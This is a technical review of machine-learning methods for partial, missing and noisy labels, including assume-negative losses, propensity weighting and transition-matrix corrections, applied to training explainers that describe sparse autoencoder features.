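A model can learn which candidate is true only if the wrong candidates vary from example to example. If two names always appear together in captions, no number of photos will show which face belongs to which name. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, express this condition through the ambiguity degree:

ε = max P(z ∈ S | x, y)

Here S is the candidate set, y is the true label of input x, and the maximum is over all inputs and all wrong labels z. The ambiguity degree is the highest probability with which any wrong label appears in S alongside the true one, and it must be below 1.

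The reason is simple. When a classifier gives a wrong answer, that answer falls outside the candidate set with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The classifier's error rate is therefore at most

P(answer ∉ S) / (1 − ε)

Measuring the numerator doesn't require any true labels. If ε is 0.5 and 3 percent of the answers fall outside their candidate sets, at most 6 percent of the answers are wrong. If ε is 1, the bound puts no limit on the share of wrong answers.

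*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) instead assumes a specific process, in which every candidate set that contains the true label is equally likely. The probability of seeing the set S is then proportional to the total probability of the labels in it, so maximum likelihood gives the loss

L = −log Σ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the candidates in S. A second method applies the ordinary loss to each candidate and weights it by the model's current probability for that candidate, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. If the model gives "retreats of any kind" a probability of 0.4 and two rivals 0.1 each, the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under the assumed process, both methods are statistically consistent.

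Both methods fail if the true description is not among the candidates. Suppose many label writers each propose three descriptions of a feature. The correct description appears in 60 percent of these sets, and the vague description "narrative text" appears in 90 percent. A model matches the candidate sets more often by answering "narrative text" than by giving the correct description, so training favors the vague answer, and more data of the same kind makes this more certain. This could easily happen with feature labels, because language models that see the same snippets may all miss the same part of what a feature responds to.

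Researchers can test a feature label in a way they can't test a name in a caption. They can compute a detection or generation score for each rival label, then keep the best one, or reject them all if they all score badly.

The partial-label loss would be a poor choice for features that are active together. If S contains all 80 true labels of an activation, the loss is zero whenever the explainer's probabilities for those labels add up to one. An explainer that always answers "punctuation" would therefore have zero loss if that label is in S. Ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the 80 labels, is at least minimized when the explainer gives them equal probabilities.

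### Treating unmarked labels as absent

Image classifiers trained with missing labels usually give each label its own probability gᵢ. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, so "person", "bicycle" and "dog" can all be near 1. But if training only rewards high probabilities for the labels that the dataset shows, the classifier can give every label a probability of 1 on every image, so training also needs a way to push probabilities down.

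The simplest solution is the "assume negative" loss, which treats every unmarked label as absent. If s is the label shown, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = −log g_s − Σ log(1 − gᵢ)

where the sum runs over all labels other than s. Most of these guesses are right. An average image in the COCO dataset has 2.9 of 80 possible labels, so only about 1.9 of its 79 unmarked labels are true.

The loss still pushes true labels down. If an image has k true labels and the dataset shows each of them equally often, a true label counts as present with probability 1/k and as absent otherwise. The loss for that label is then lowest at gᵢ = 1/k. Each true label ends up at 33 percent when there are three, and at 1.25 percent when there are 80, the same value as in cross-entropy training on sampled descriptions.

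In this ideal case the order of the labels is still correct, because absent labels end up at zero. In practice, training sets are finite and classifiers confuse similar images, so the order also becomes less accurate. Cole and colleagues measured this effect by taking fully labeled datasets, keeping one random true label per training image and testing on complete labels. They used mean average precision, for which a perfect score is 100. For each label, this metric ranks the test images by the classifier's score and averages the precision at the position of each image that has the label. It then averages the results over all labels.

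On COCO, a network trained on all labels scored 75.8, and one trained with the assume-negative loss scored 64.1. Cole and colleagues also trained a network on one true label per image plus all the correctly marked absent labels, and it scored 70.5. Treating true labels as absent therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 11.7 lost points, and having only one true label per image accounts for the other 5.3.

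By contrast, removing every false negative recovered only about 2 of the 13 points lost on CUB, a dataset of bird photos with 312 attributes. The score was 32.1 with all labels, 19.1 with one label per image, and 21.3 with one label per image and no false negatives. CUB has few images and about 31 true labels per image, so keeping only one label per image cuts the average number of positive training examples per attribute from about 480 to about 15.

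Explainer training data resembles CUB more than COCO. A million activations with one label each, spread evenly over a dictionary of 65,000 features, would give each feature about 15 examples. Using all 80 labels per activation would give it about 1,230. If the comparison holds, a correction that only stops training from lowering the scores of missing true labels would help little, and adding more of those labels to the training data would help more.

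The damage on COCO was also greater when Cole and colleagues trained the whole network (12 points) than when they trained only a linear classifier on fixed image features (8 points). They suspect that false negatives do more harm when they can alter the image features.

### Constraints and estimated labels

Cole and colleagues tried to replace the assumption that unmarked labels are absent with a weaker one, that the average number of true labels per image is known. For each batch of images, their expected-positives constraint adds up the classifier's probabilities, divides by the number of images to get k̂, and adds the penalty

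R = ((k̂ − k)/L)²

where k is the true average and L is the number of possible labels. The rest of the loss rewards high probabilities for the labels shown. The classifier can then give high probabilities to unmarked labels as long as it doesn't give them to too many. By itself, the constraint did little. It beat the assume-negative loss in six of eight comparisons, but by more than one point in only one of them.

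Their stronger method also estimates the missing labels, using a table that holds a probability for every label of every training image. Training adjusts the classifier and the table to agree with each other, while both have to fit the observed labels and the expected number of positives. The rationale is that networks learn labels related to an image's content faster than arbitrary ones, so the table should become more accurate as training proceeds.

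With a linear classifier on VOC, a dataset of everyday photos with 20 categories, this method scored 86.5. Training on all labels, which uses 20 times as many, scored 86.7. On COCO, the method scored 66.3, compared with 70.0 for all labels and 62.3 for the assume-negative loss. On CUB, it scored 16.2, below the 17.2 for the assume-negative loss and far below the 29.1 for all labels.

Cole and colleagues found that estimating the average number of true labels from five fully labeled images would probably work about as well as using the true average. The table is a bigger obstacle for explainers, because a million activations and 65,000 labels would require 65 billion entries, or 260 gigabytes at four bytes each.

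Other researchers estimate the missing labels differently. Arroyo (2023), in *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, trains a teacher network on examples with one positive label each, then trains a student network on the teacher's predictions as if they were complete labels. Tran et al. (2025), in *More Reliable Pseudo-Labels, Better Performance*, combine generated labels with a loss designed to tolerate errors in them.

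### The image benchmarks up to 2026

Published scores are hard to compare because the networks and tuning differ. For example, *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) lists 70.9 on COCO for Cole and colleagues' label-estimation method, while Gharib and colleagues measured 66.9. Gharib and colleagues therefore reran several methods with the same network. They also tested how much knowing the number of true labels helps.

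Their basic method needs only the average and maximum number of labels per image. It penalizes the probability of an unmarked label only when it falls outside a plausible range, about 2 to 22 percent on COCO. A second version uses the exact number of labels in each image and pushes the sum of the highest probabilities toward that number.

*Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common each label is from the images that score above a threshold for it. If 5 percent of all images pass the threshold, but 50 percent of the images annotated with the label do, the label's estimated frequency is 5/50, or 10 percent. Training then keeps the classifier's average probability for each label close to this estimate. The paper's score for the assume-negative loss is within 0.2 points of Gharib and colleagues' score on every dataset, so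 the two papers' results are roughly comparable.

| Training method | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true labels per image | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 31.4 |
| All labels | 89.6 | 76.4 | 52.1 | 32.7 |
| Assume negative | 85.5 | 64.3 | 42.7 | 18.7 |
| Label estimation (Cole and colleagues) | 88.1 | 66.9 | 41.7 | 14.5 |
| Average and maximum number of labels | 89.0 | 71.4 | 49.2 | 21.6 |
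| Exact number of labels per image | 89.7 | 73.5 | 50.9 | 21.7 |
| Estimated label frequencies (Liu and colleagues) | 89.9 | 74.9 | 50.0 | 22.2 |

On the three datasets with few labels per image, the best methods perform almost as well as training on all labels. On CUB they close only about a quarter of the gap, and even knowing the exact number of labels in each image barely helps. Gharib and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that knowing the number may do little to identify the true labels when most of them are missing.

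Most of these scores also depend on tuning with a fully labeled validation set, which real projects with single labels lack. When Gharib and colleagues tuned with single labels instead, the score of one of the strongest older methods dropped from 73.1 to 70.7 on COCO, while most of the others barely changed.

### Labeling rates and reweighting by k

If the probability that a true label gets into the dataset is known, a correction can use it directly. In positive-unlabeled learning this probability is called the propensity. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the positive ones, so that every positive has the same propensity c. Then

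P(labeled | x) = c · P(positive | x)

A classifier trained to tell labeled from unlabeled examples therefore gives probabilities that are wrong only by a constant factor. If a quarter of all positives have labels and the classifier gives an example a 0.2 probability of being labeled, the true probability that the example is positive is 0.8.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) objects that most such data are biased, for example because annotators pick the more obvious positives. The assumption can also fail for explainers, even when the sampler treats all active features equally, because each active feature's label enters the dataset with probability 1/k(x), and k(x), the number of active features, varies across activations.

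For example, a label that is certainly true has a 2.5 percent probability of being shown if 40 features are active, and 0.5 percent if 200 are active. Dividing these probabilities by a constant propensity of 1/80 would give 2 and 0.4. Multiplying each by its own number of active features, k, gives the correct value of 1 in both cases.

The same idea gives a corrected training loss. Suppose a classifier has a separate probability gᵢ for each feature label. With complete labels, its loss on one activation would be

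L_full = −Σ_active log gᵢ − Σ_inactive log(1 − gᵢ)

Training shows only one label s, drawn evenly from the k active ones. For any quantity aᵢ, the average of k·a_s over these draws is the sum of aᵢ over the active features. This makes it possible to start by treating every label as absent and then correct for the active ones:

L_k = −Σ_all log(1 − gᵢ) − k log( g_s / (1 − g_s) )

On average, the last term replaces log(1 − gᵢ) with log gᵢ for each active feature, so the expected value of L_k is exactly L_full. The correction requires only k and uniform sampling.

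The correction is risky if each activation keeps one stored label, because the model can then lower the loss without limit by pushing g_s toward 1. With k = 80, raising g_s from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by about 180. Drawing a new label on each pass prevents this on average, and a lower bound on the loss would also prevent it. Liu and colleagues deal with a similar problem by taking the absolute value of one term.

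An explainer that writes text can't be trained on L_k directly, because it has no fixed list of labels to sum over and its output probabilities must sum to one. Training can instead multiply each example's cross-entropy by k, but this changes less. If the explainer can tell an activation apart from all others, every label of that activation gets the same weight, so the optimal probability of each label is still 1/k.

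The weight matters when the explainer can't distinguish several activations. In the earlier counterexample, unweighted training ranked label C first, although A was more likely to be true. Weighting by k ranks the labels in order of how likely they are to be true, with probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.27 for C, though the explainer still gives one description at a time.

Some corrections for images overlook the 1/k. In *One Positive Label is Sufficient*, Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2022) derive what they call an unbiased estimate of the fully labeled loss, but they treat the probability that a label is shown as equal to the probability that it is true. If an image has three labels that are certain to be true, each is shown with probability 1/3 but true with probability 1. The error only rescales the loss of each image, so a sufficiently flexible model would still have the same optimum.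 A more serious limitation is that the formula needs the probability of every missing label, which the method has to estimate because the dataset doesn't contain it.

Liu and colleagues assume that the images shown with a label are a random sample of all images that have it. This assumption fails if each image's single label is drawn evenly from all the labels that apply, because a photo of a dog alone always gets the label "dog", while a photo of a dog and nine other labeled things gets it a tenth of the time. Their method still has the highest score in three of the four columns among methods trained on single labels, so the failed assumption may do little harm on these datasets.

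### When the most prominent label is shown most often

People who label photos tend to name whatever stands out. Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023), in *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, imitated this on COCO by choosing labels in proportion to the area each category covers. Drawing feature labels in proportion to activation strength uses the same formula, with strength in place of area. The average score of four training methods was 7.3 points lower than with evenly drawn labels. The method that scored best with evenly drawn labels lost the most, falling from 70.7 to 61.2.

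Always showing only the largest category has an even greater effect. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained on all COCO labels scored 79.2. When only the largest category was shown, uncorrected training scored 46.1, and the paper's own method, the best of the twelve compared, scored 58.4.

Part of the problem is that prominent examples of a category look different from the others. Jin and colleagues found that handbags that were the most salient object in their photos differed systematically from handbags in the background, so a classifier that learns from the salient handbags may miss the background ones. The same could happen with features if their strong and weak activations occur in different contexts.

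For sampling by strength, the correction follows from the propensity. If the sampler draws feature i with probability fᵢ(x)/F(x), where F(x) is the sum of all strengths, the weight is the inverse:

wᵢ = F(x) / fᵢ(x)

If we replace k with w_s in L_k, the average loss again equals L_full, because the weight cancels the sampling probability. In an explainer's cross-entropy, the same weight makes every active feature count equally on average, so the optimum returns to 1/k for each label.

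This correction adds noise. In the earlier example, where each strength is 20, 5 or 0.5 and they total 100, the weights are 5, 20 and 200. If every label had a loss of 1, an even draw with weight k would give exactly 80 each time, while sampling by strength would average 80 with a standard deviation of 88. If the aim is to treat labels equally, it is better to draw them evenly in the first place.

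No weight can help a label that the sampler never draws, because its propensity is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

In most applications the propensity is also unknown. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* explains that current methods have to estimate the propensity or make restrictive assumptions about how labels were chosen. *Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions* (2026) argues that one cannot separate annotators' preferences from the meaning of the labels with a single source of annotations, but generally can with several sources whose preferences differ.

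Developers who sample feature labels set the propensities themselves, so they know them. But for explainers trained on questions about a source text, such as LatentQA, nobody knows how likely the language model that wrote the questions was to cover any given fact. Using several question-writing models with different tendencies might reveal some of those tendencies.

### Training on the whole active set

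Image researchers need these estimates because complete labels take a lot of work to collect. For an explainer, running the sparse autoencoder on an activation gives every active feature, its strength and the exact value of k. Existing labels then describe the features that have them. Researchers may therefore be able to close the gap between single labels and all labels without an estimator.

The target has to be one text that lists all k labels, because averaging the loss over the labels would not change the optimum. Suppose the training program shuffles the labels each time. After the explainer has written m different labels, each of the remaining k − m is equally likely to come next, so the cross-entropy optimum gives each of them a probability of 1/(k − m) and gives labels already written a probability of zero. An optimal explainer would therefore write each label once and then stop,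 with a recall of 100 percent.

Listing the labels from the strongest feature to the weakest would make the order predictable and put the main themes first. A target with 80 labels would still be 800 tokens long at ten tokens per label, and many labels would describe features that barely fire. A developer could list only features above a certain strength, but the explainer would then learn to leave out the weaker ones.

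The active set is complete only relative to the dictionary. If an activation contains information that no feature expresses, no list of features will include it, and an explainer trained on such lists learns to end its explanation without mentioning it. Features without labels are also missing from the lists. In the terms of positive-unlabeled learning, both the unexpressed information and the unlabeled features have a propensity of zero.

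Label estimation could in principle fill some of these gaps. For example, a language model could read the source passage and propose more descriptions. But the passage may contain facts that the activation does not, so some of these descriptions would be false.

It is also harder to be certain that a label doesn't apply when labels are free text than when they come from a fixed list of categories. A feature labeled "words about reversal" may be inactive at the word "retreat" while another labeled "verbs of return" is active, even though the inactive feature's label fairly describes the word. So even when the full set of active features is known, a correction that pushes down the labels of all inactive features would push down some true descriptions.

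| Correction | Main assumptions | Does it carry over to free text? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidate labels | Exactly one candidate is true, and no wrong candidate always accompanies it | Only for rival explanations of one feature, where scoring each candidate is simpler |
| Assuming that unmarked labels are absent | Nearly all unmarked labels are false | Cross-entropy already has a similar effect, including the harm to true labels |
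| Expected-positives constraint | The average number of true labels is known, and each label has its own probability | No, because the probabilities of all texts sum to one |
| Estimating missing labels | True labels are easier to learn than false ones | Unnecessary for labeled features in the dictionary; possible but error-prone for other content |
| Weighting by k | The sampler draws evenly from the active set | Yes, but it only changes the ranking when the explainer confuses activations |
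| Weighting by inverse strength | The sampler draws in proportion to strength and can draw every active feature | Yes, but it is noisy, and an even draw achieves the same |
| Listing the whole active set | The dictionary covers the activation's content, and the labels are true | Yes, at the cost of long targets; content outside the dictionary stays missing |

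## Theories of wrong labels and the corrections they offer

Most corrections for missing labels assume that the labels in the dataset are true. Researchers who study label noise ask what a model learns when some of its labels are false. This depends on both the number of errors and their pattern. A model can learn well from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors differ from one another, but it copies an error that many of its labels share.

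### Three kinds of label noise

The usual way to describe label noise is a table called the transition matrix. If y is the true label of an input x and ỹ is the label in the dataset, its entries are

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i, x)

Row i gives the probability that an input whose true label is i receives each possible label. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the label is right.

Noise is symmetric if all wrong labels are equally likely, whatever the input. For example, a software fault might replace a tenth of all labels with random ones. Noise is class-dependent if the errors depend only on the true label, as when annotators label 20 percent of wolves as dogs. Noise is instance-dependent if the errors also depend on the input, as when annotators are wrong mainly about wolves photographed in gardens. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise* that there are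 several algorithms for instance-dependent noise but relatively little theory.

Errors in feature labels are instance-dependent, meaning that some features are more likely to be mislabeled than others. A label writer that works from 32-token snippets will rarely be wrong about a feature for city names, but often about one that depends on longer context. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that even instance-dependent noise is a poor description of labels written by a rule or a model. Each of these labels is either right or wrong, and no random process corrupts it. The errors act like random noise only to the extent that the model trained on the labels can't predict them from its own input.

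### When the most probable label stays correct

Suppose there are C possible labels and symmetric noise makes a share ρ of them wrong. The right label then appears with probability 1 − ρ and each wrong label with probability ρ/(C − 1). The right label is still the most probable one as long as

1 − ρ > ρ/(C − 1), that is, ρ < (C − 1)/C

With two labels, this allows an error rate of up to 50 percent, and with ten labels up to 90 percent. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this threshold, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy as data grows, without any correction.

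For other kinds of noise, Zhu and colleagues prove that when every input has exactly one right label, the most probable label stays correct if and only if, for every input, the right label is more common than any single wrong one. They also prove that when inputs can be ambiguous, only noise that spreads its errors evenly is guaranteed to leave the most probable label unchanged. Suppose a photo shows a wolf with probability 55 percent and a dog with probability 45 percent, and annotators call 20 percent of wolves dogs. The label "wolf" then has a probability of 44 percent and "dog" 56 percent, so "dog" becomes the most probable label.

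More data does not help on inputs where the most probable label is wrong. If that label is wrong for a share ε of the inputs and there are C classes, then in the worst case any method that uses only the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε(C − 1)/C higher than the best classifier's. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) contains a similar result for two classes, with a lower bound on the error proportional to the noise level.

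In practice, the share of examples whose most probable label is wrong can be much smaller than the error rate. CIFAR-10N contains small photos in ten classes, labeled by human annotators, and 40 percent of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most probable label is wrong for at most 4 percent of the photos. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a pretrained image network without correcting for noise, and it reached 95.7 percent accuracy. On a version with 100 classes, the same method scored 83.2 percent, while the best of the four specialized methods they compared scored 73.8 percent. Training a whole network on noisy labels worked much worse. Pepper and colleagues' small adapter resembles the linear classifier more than the whole network.

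### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose a large group of features all respond to words about retreat and are so similar that the explainer can't tell them apart. A labeling pipeline gives 40 percent of them the correct label, "words about retreat". In one version, the other 60 percent get sixty different wrong labels, such as "maritime law" and "past participles", each applied to 1 percent of the features. In the other version, they all get the label "narrative text", which is wrong because the features also fire in contracts and news reports.

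With enough data, an explainer trained with cross-entropy reproduces these percentages, so a description sampled from it is right 40 percent of the time in both versions. Its most probable description is always right when the errors are scattered and always wrong when they are concentrated.

With less data, the result depends partly on chance. The table shows the probability, assuming independent errors, that the correct label is the single most common one among the features the explainer pools.

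| Similar features pooled | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2% |

So more data of the same kind removes scattered errors and entrenches concentrated ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested both patterns on images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. For every correctly labeled digit, they added 100 randomly labeled ones. About ten of those 100 labels are right by chance, so the correct digit had about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit had about 10. The best network still recognized 91 percent of new digits. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, they then made one wrong label more common than the other wrong labels. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until that label was about as common as the correct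 one.

To reach 90 percent accuracy, the networks still needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

### The pooling condition

Pooling recovers the correct label if that label is more common than any single wrong one among the inputs that a model treats alike. Lang and colleagues state a related condition, called expansion, which roughly requires that wrongly labeled inputs have many correctly labeled neighbors. A model that gives neighbors the same answer can't reproduce the wrong labels without also giving wrong answers for many correctly labeled inputs, which raises its training loss. Their theorem assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong, so it does not cover the example with 60 percent errors, although the reasoning is similar.

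The pooled features must also share the same correct label. Suppose an explainer confuses ten equally common kinds of feature, each with a different correct label that the pipeline finds 40 percent of the time. Each correct label then makes up only 4 percent of the pool, so a generic wrong label that makes up 6 percent would be the most common.

Pooling also fails if the explainer can predict which labels are wrong. For example, a pipeline might label every feature "narrative text" if it affects the model's output but has no clear pattern in the input. If the explainer can recognize such features from their directions, it will learn to repeat the wrong label for them while labeling other features correctly.

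A wrong string can also be the most common output when correct outputs are worded in many ways. If fifty wordings evenly split the 40 percent of outputs that are correct, each makes up 0.8 percent, less than any of the sixty wrong strings. Grouping outputs by meaning also solves this problem when the errors are scattered.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model at the cross-entropy optimum, sampled without changing its probabilities, never does better on average than the best of the experts whose data it learned from. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote and can outperform the best expert. In experiments with online chess games, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers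 attribute to a lack of diversity in the data.

For whole activations, the vote is complicated by the many true answers. Suppose that 80 features are active, each with a different correct label, and that a sampled label is right 40 percent of the time. Each correct label then has a probability of only 0.5 percent. The effect of lowering the temperature to 0.5 depends on the errors, if it applies to complete descriptions:

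| Wrong labels | Samples that are right at temperature 1 | Samples that are right at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty different strings for each feature | 40% | 96% |
| The same sixty strings for all features | 40% | 25% |
| One generic string for all features | 40% | under 1% |

In the first case, all 80 correct labels remain equally likely, so lowering the temperature moderately removes most errors without reducing the variety of true descriptions. In the other two cases, lowering it makes the explainer less accurate.

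### Memorizing individual labels

A model with enough parameters can also learn each wrong label separately. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily this happens by replacing all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with random ones. One of their networks, Inception, fitted 100 percent of the random training labels but scored 9.8 percent on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels without regularization, it also fitted 100 percent and scored 85.8 percent on test images. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels.

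This raised the question of why networks generalize when they could memorize. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn shared patterns first and individual exceptions later. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

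A likely reason is that correct labels on similar inputs push the parameters in the same direction, while scattered errors push them in different directions and partly cancel out. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), correctly labeled examples dominate the overall gradient in the first phase of training, so the network predicts the true labels even for many inputs whose training labels are wrong.

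*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in small language models. Du and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 four-digit additions, of which 5 percent had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 the model answered nearly all of the mislabeled problems correctly, although it had never been shown their correct answers. After step 5,000 it started to memorize the wrong answers. Even then, Du and colleagues could read the first digit of the correct answer from the model's second layer about half the time.

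Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, using the whole dataset for each update. In the earliest phase, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu explain that a wrongly labeled example can produce a larger gradient. They also found that networks trained with 80 percent wrong labels had learned the correct rule internally. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights restored nearly perfect accuracy. This filter relies on the known mathematical form of the solution, and no such form is known for descriptions of features.

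*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) also found that networks memorize real human labeling errors more easily than synthetic errors at the same rate, because people tend to make mistakes on misleading images.

An explainer that trains for only one pass has little chance to memorize individual labels, and a small adapter may lack the capacity to do so. At 16 bits each, the 4,097 trainable values in Pepper and colleagues' adapter could store less than 1.5 bits per training label. But an explainer can learn a concentrated error without memorizing individual labels, because "narrative text" is a shared pattern, and even the adapter's single learned offset could make that label more likely. Early stopping and small adapters therefore protect mainly against scattered errors, which pooling would also remove.

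### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the transition matrix is known, training can account for the errors directly. Natarajan and colleagues derived such a correction in 2013. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to many classes and describes two versions of it.

Forward correction changes the predictions before comparing them with the labels. If the model gives true label j a probability pⱼ, the loss for an observed label i is

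L = −log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ pⱼ

In the example with concentrated errors, the row for "words about retreat" has 0.4 for the right label and 0.6 for "narrative text". If the model assigns all its probability to "words about retreat", the row converts this into a prediction of 40 percent "words about retreat" and 60 percent "narrative text". This matches the data exactly, so the model can minimize the loss by predicting the correct label, even though most of the observed labels are wrong.

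Backward correction changes the losses instead, by multiplying them by the inverse of the matrix. Suppose "narrative text" is always labeled correctly when it is the true description. Write ℓ_R and ℓ_N for the ordinary losses on "words about retreat" and "narrative text". The corrected loss is 2.5ℓ_R − 1.5ℓ_N when the observed label is "words about retreat" and ℓ_N when it is "narrative text". For the features that respond to retreat, the average is

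0.4(2.5ℓ_R − 1.5ℓ_N) + 0.6ℓ_N = ℓ_R

which is the loss on the true label. The correction is exact on average, but the larger coefficients make individual updates noisier.

Patrini and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, by moving 60 percent of the labels in each class to a single related class. The concentrated version of the example has the same error pattern.

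| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 68.5 |
| 60% concentrated errors, no correction | 17.1 |
| Backward correction, known matrix | 36.8 |
| Forward correction, known matrix | 68.4 |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 15.9 |

Forward correction removed nearly all the damage when it used the true matrix, but it did not help when it used an estimated one. The estimation method assumes that every class has some "perfect" examples, which certainly belong to it. It trains a network on the noisy labels. For each class, it finds the input to which the network gives that class the highest probability and uses the network's predictions for that input as the class's row in the matrix. Patrini and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for this to work. The noise pattern is also a problem, because if 60 percent of beavers have the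 label "dolphin" but only 40 percent of dolphins do, the input with the highest probability for "dolphin" will probably be a beaver.

Feature labels make estimation much harder. A matrix for 65,000 fixed labels has more than 4 billion entries, and if a label can be any sentence, the matrix's size has no useful limit. Many sentences appear only once in the data, so nobody can estimate how often the pipeline replaces one with another.

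A matrix over clusters of meaning might be feasible. If researchers sorted the labels into 300 clusters, such as "movement", "legal language" and "generic text", the matrix would have 90,000 entries. To measure only how often each kind of feature gets a generic label, they would need just 300 numbers, which they could estimate by checking a sample of features from each cluster by hand. Forward correction would then need the explainer's probability for each cluster, summed over many wordings. It would also assume that errors depend only on the cluster, which is only approximately true because two features about movement can differ in how hard they are to label.

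Clean labels may be more useful as training data than for estimating the matrix. Patrini and colleagues also used a million clothing photos with noisy labels and 50,000 with clean ones. Training on the noisy photos gave 68.9 percent accuracy without correction and 69.8 percent with forward correction. Training on the clean photos alone gave 75.2 percent. The best result, 80.4 percent, came from training on the noisy photos with forward correction and then on the clean ones.

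### Robust losses and small-loss selection

Some losses tolerate symmetric noise without a transition matrix. One example is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the observed label. Added up over all C labels, this loss is always C − 1, whatever the model predicts. If ℓ is the loss on the true label, the average loss under symmetric noise is therefore

(1 − ρC/(C − 1)) ℓ + ρ

When ρ is below (C − 1)/C, the coefficient of ℓ is positive, so the prediction that minimizes the noisy loss also minimizes the clean loss.

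This loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the most common label. That is ideal when errors are scattered, but when they are concentrated, the model would always answer "narrative text". Cross-entropy would still leave 40 percent of the probability on the true label. For an activation with 80 true labels, a model trained with this loss would learn to give only one of them.

A model trained with this loss also learns unlikely text very slowly. The gradient for the observed label's score is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the label's probability, so a description that starts with a probability of one in a million gets a gradient about a million times smaller than it would under cross-entropy. Robust losses were also hard to train in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, cross-entropy scored 68.5 percent, while three robust losses scored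 58.2, 50.9 and 1.4 percent. With 60 percent concentrated errors, none of the three beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, although two did on MNIST.

Small-loss selection uses the order in which networks learn. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that examples with a consistently small training loss are probably labeled correctly. A training program can therefore drop the examples with the largest losses. According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), such methods drop a growing share of examples as training goes on, to keep the network from memorizing noisy labels.

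Selecting labels by their loss works when the errors are scattered. Once an explainer has learned the label percentages, the loss is 0.92 for the correct label and 4.6 for each wrong one. When the errors are concentrated, the wrong label "narrative text" has a loss of only 0.51, so the program would keep the wrong labels and drop the correct ones.

With text labels, longer descriptions and rarer words also have larger losses, even when the labels are true. "Verbs of return or reversal" may have a larger loss than "common verbs" for reasons unrelated to the feature. A fairer measure would take the explainer's loss on a label when it receives the activation and subtract its loss on the same label when it doesn't. A generic label is easy to predict with or without the activation, so it would score badly. The measure would still miss wrong labels that the explainer can predict from the activation.

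*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related approach, label refurbishment, which trains a model on a mixture of the given label and the model's own prediction. Patrini and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-100 with 60 percent concentrated errors, and these scored 16.3 and 17.0, compared with 17.1 for no correction. If the model has already learned the shared error, mixing in its predictions only repeats that error.

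### Combining several label writers

Another way to find errors is to collect several labels for each feature. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates each annotator's reliability from how often the annotators agree. It assumes that annotators make errors independently, given the true label.

Suppose two language models label a feature independently, and each is right 40 percent of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over sixty wrong labels, both models give the right label 16 percent of the time and the same wrong label only 0.6 percent of the time, so they are right in 96 percent of the cases where they agree. If the only wrong label is "narrative text", they agree on it 36 percent of the time, and they are right in only 31 percent of the cases where they agree. This happens even though neither model copies the other, because both make the same mistake.

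*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why unlabeled data can't solve this problem. If all annotators share an error, their answers look the same as correct answers would if the truth were different. Comparing annotators therefore reveals only how their errors differ. For a model that is linear in its training labels, Li and Cai show that a set of clean labels can supply the missing information. The number of clean labels needed to choose among annotators depends on the number of annotators, not on the size of the trained model's representation.

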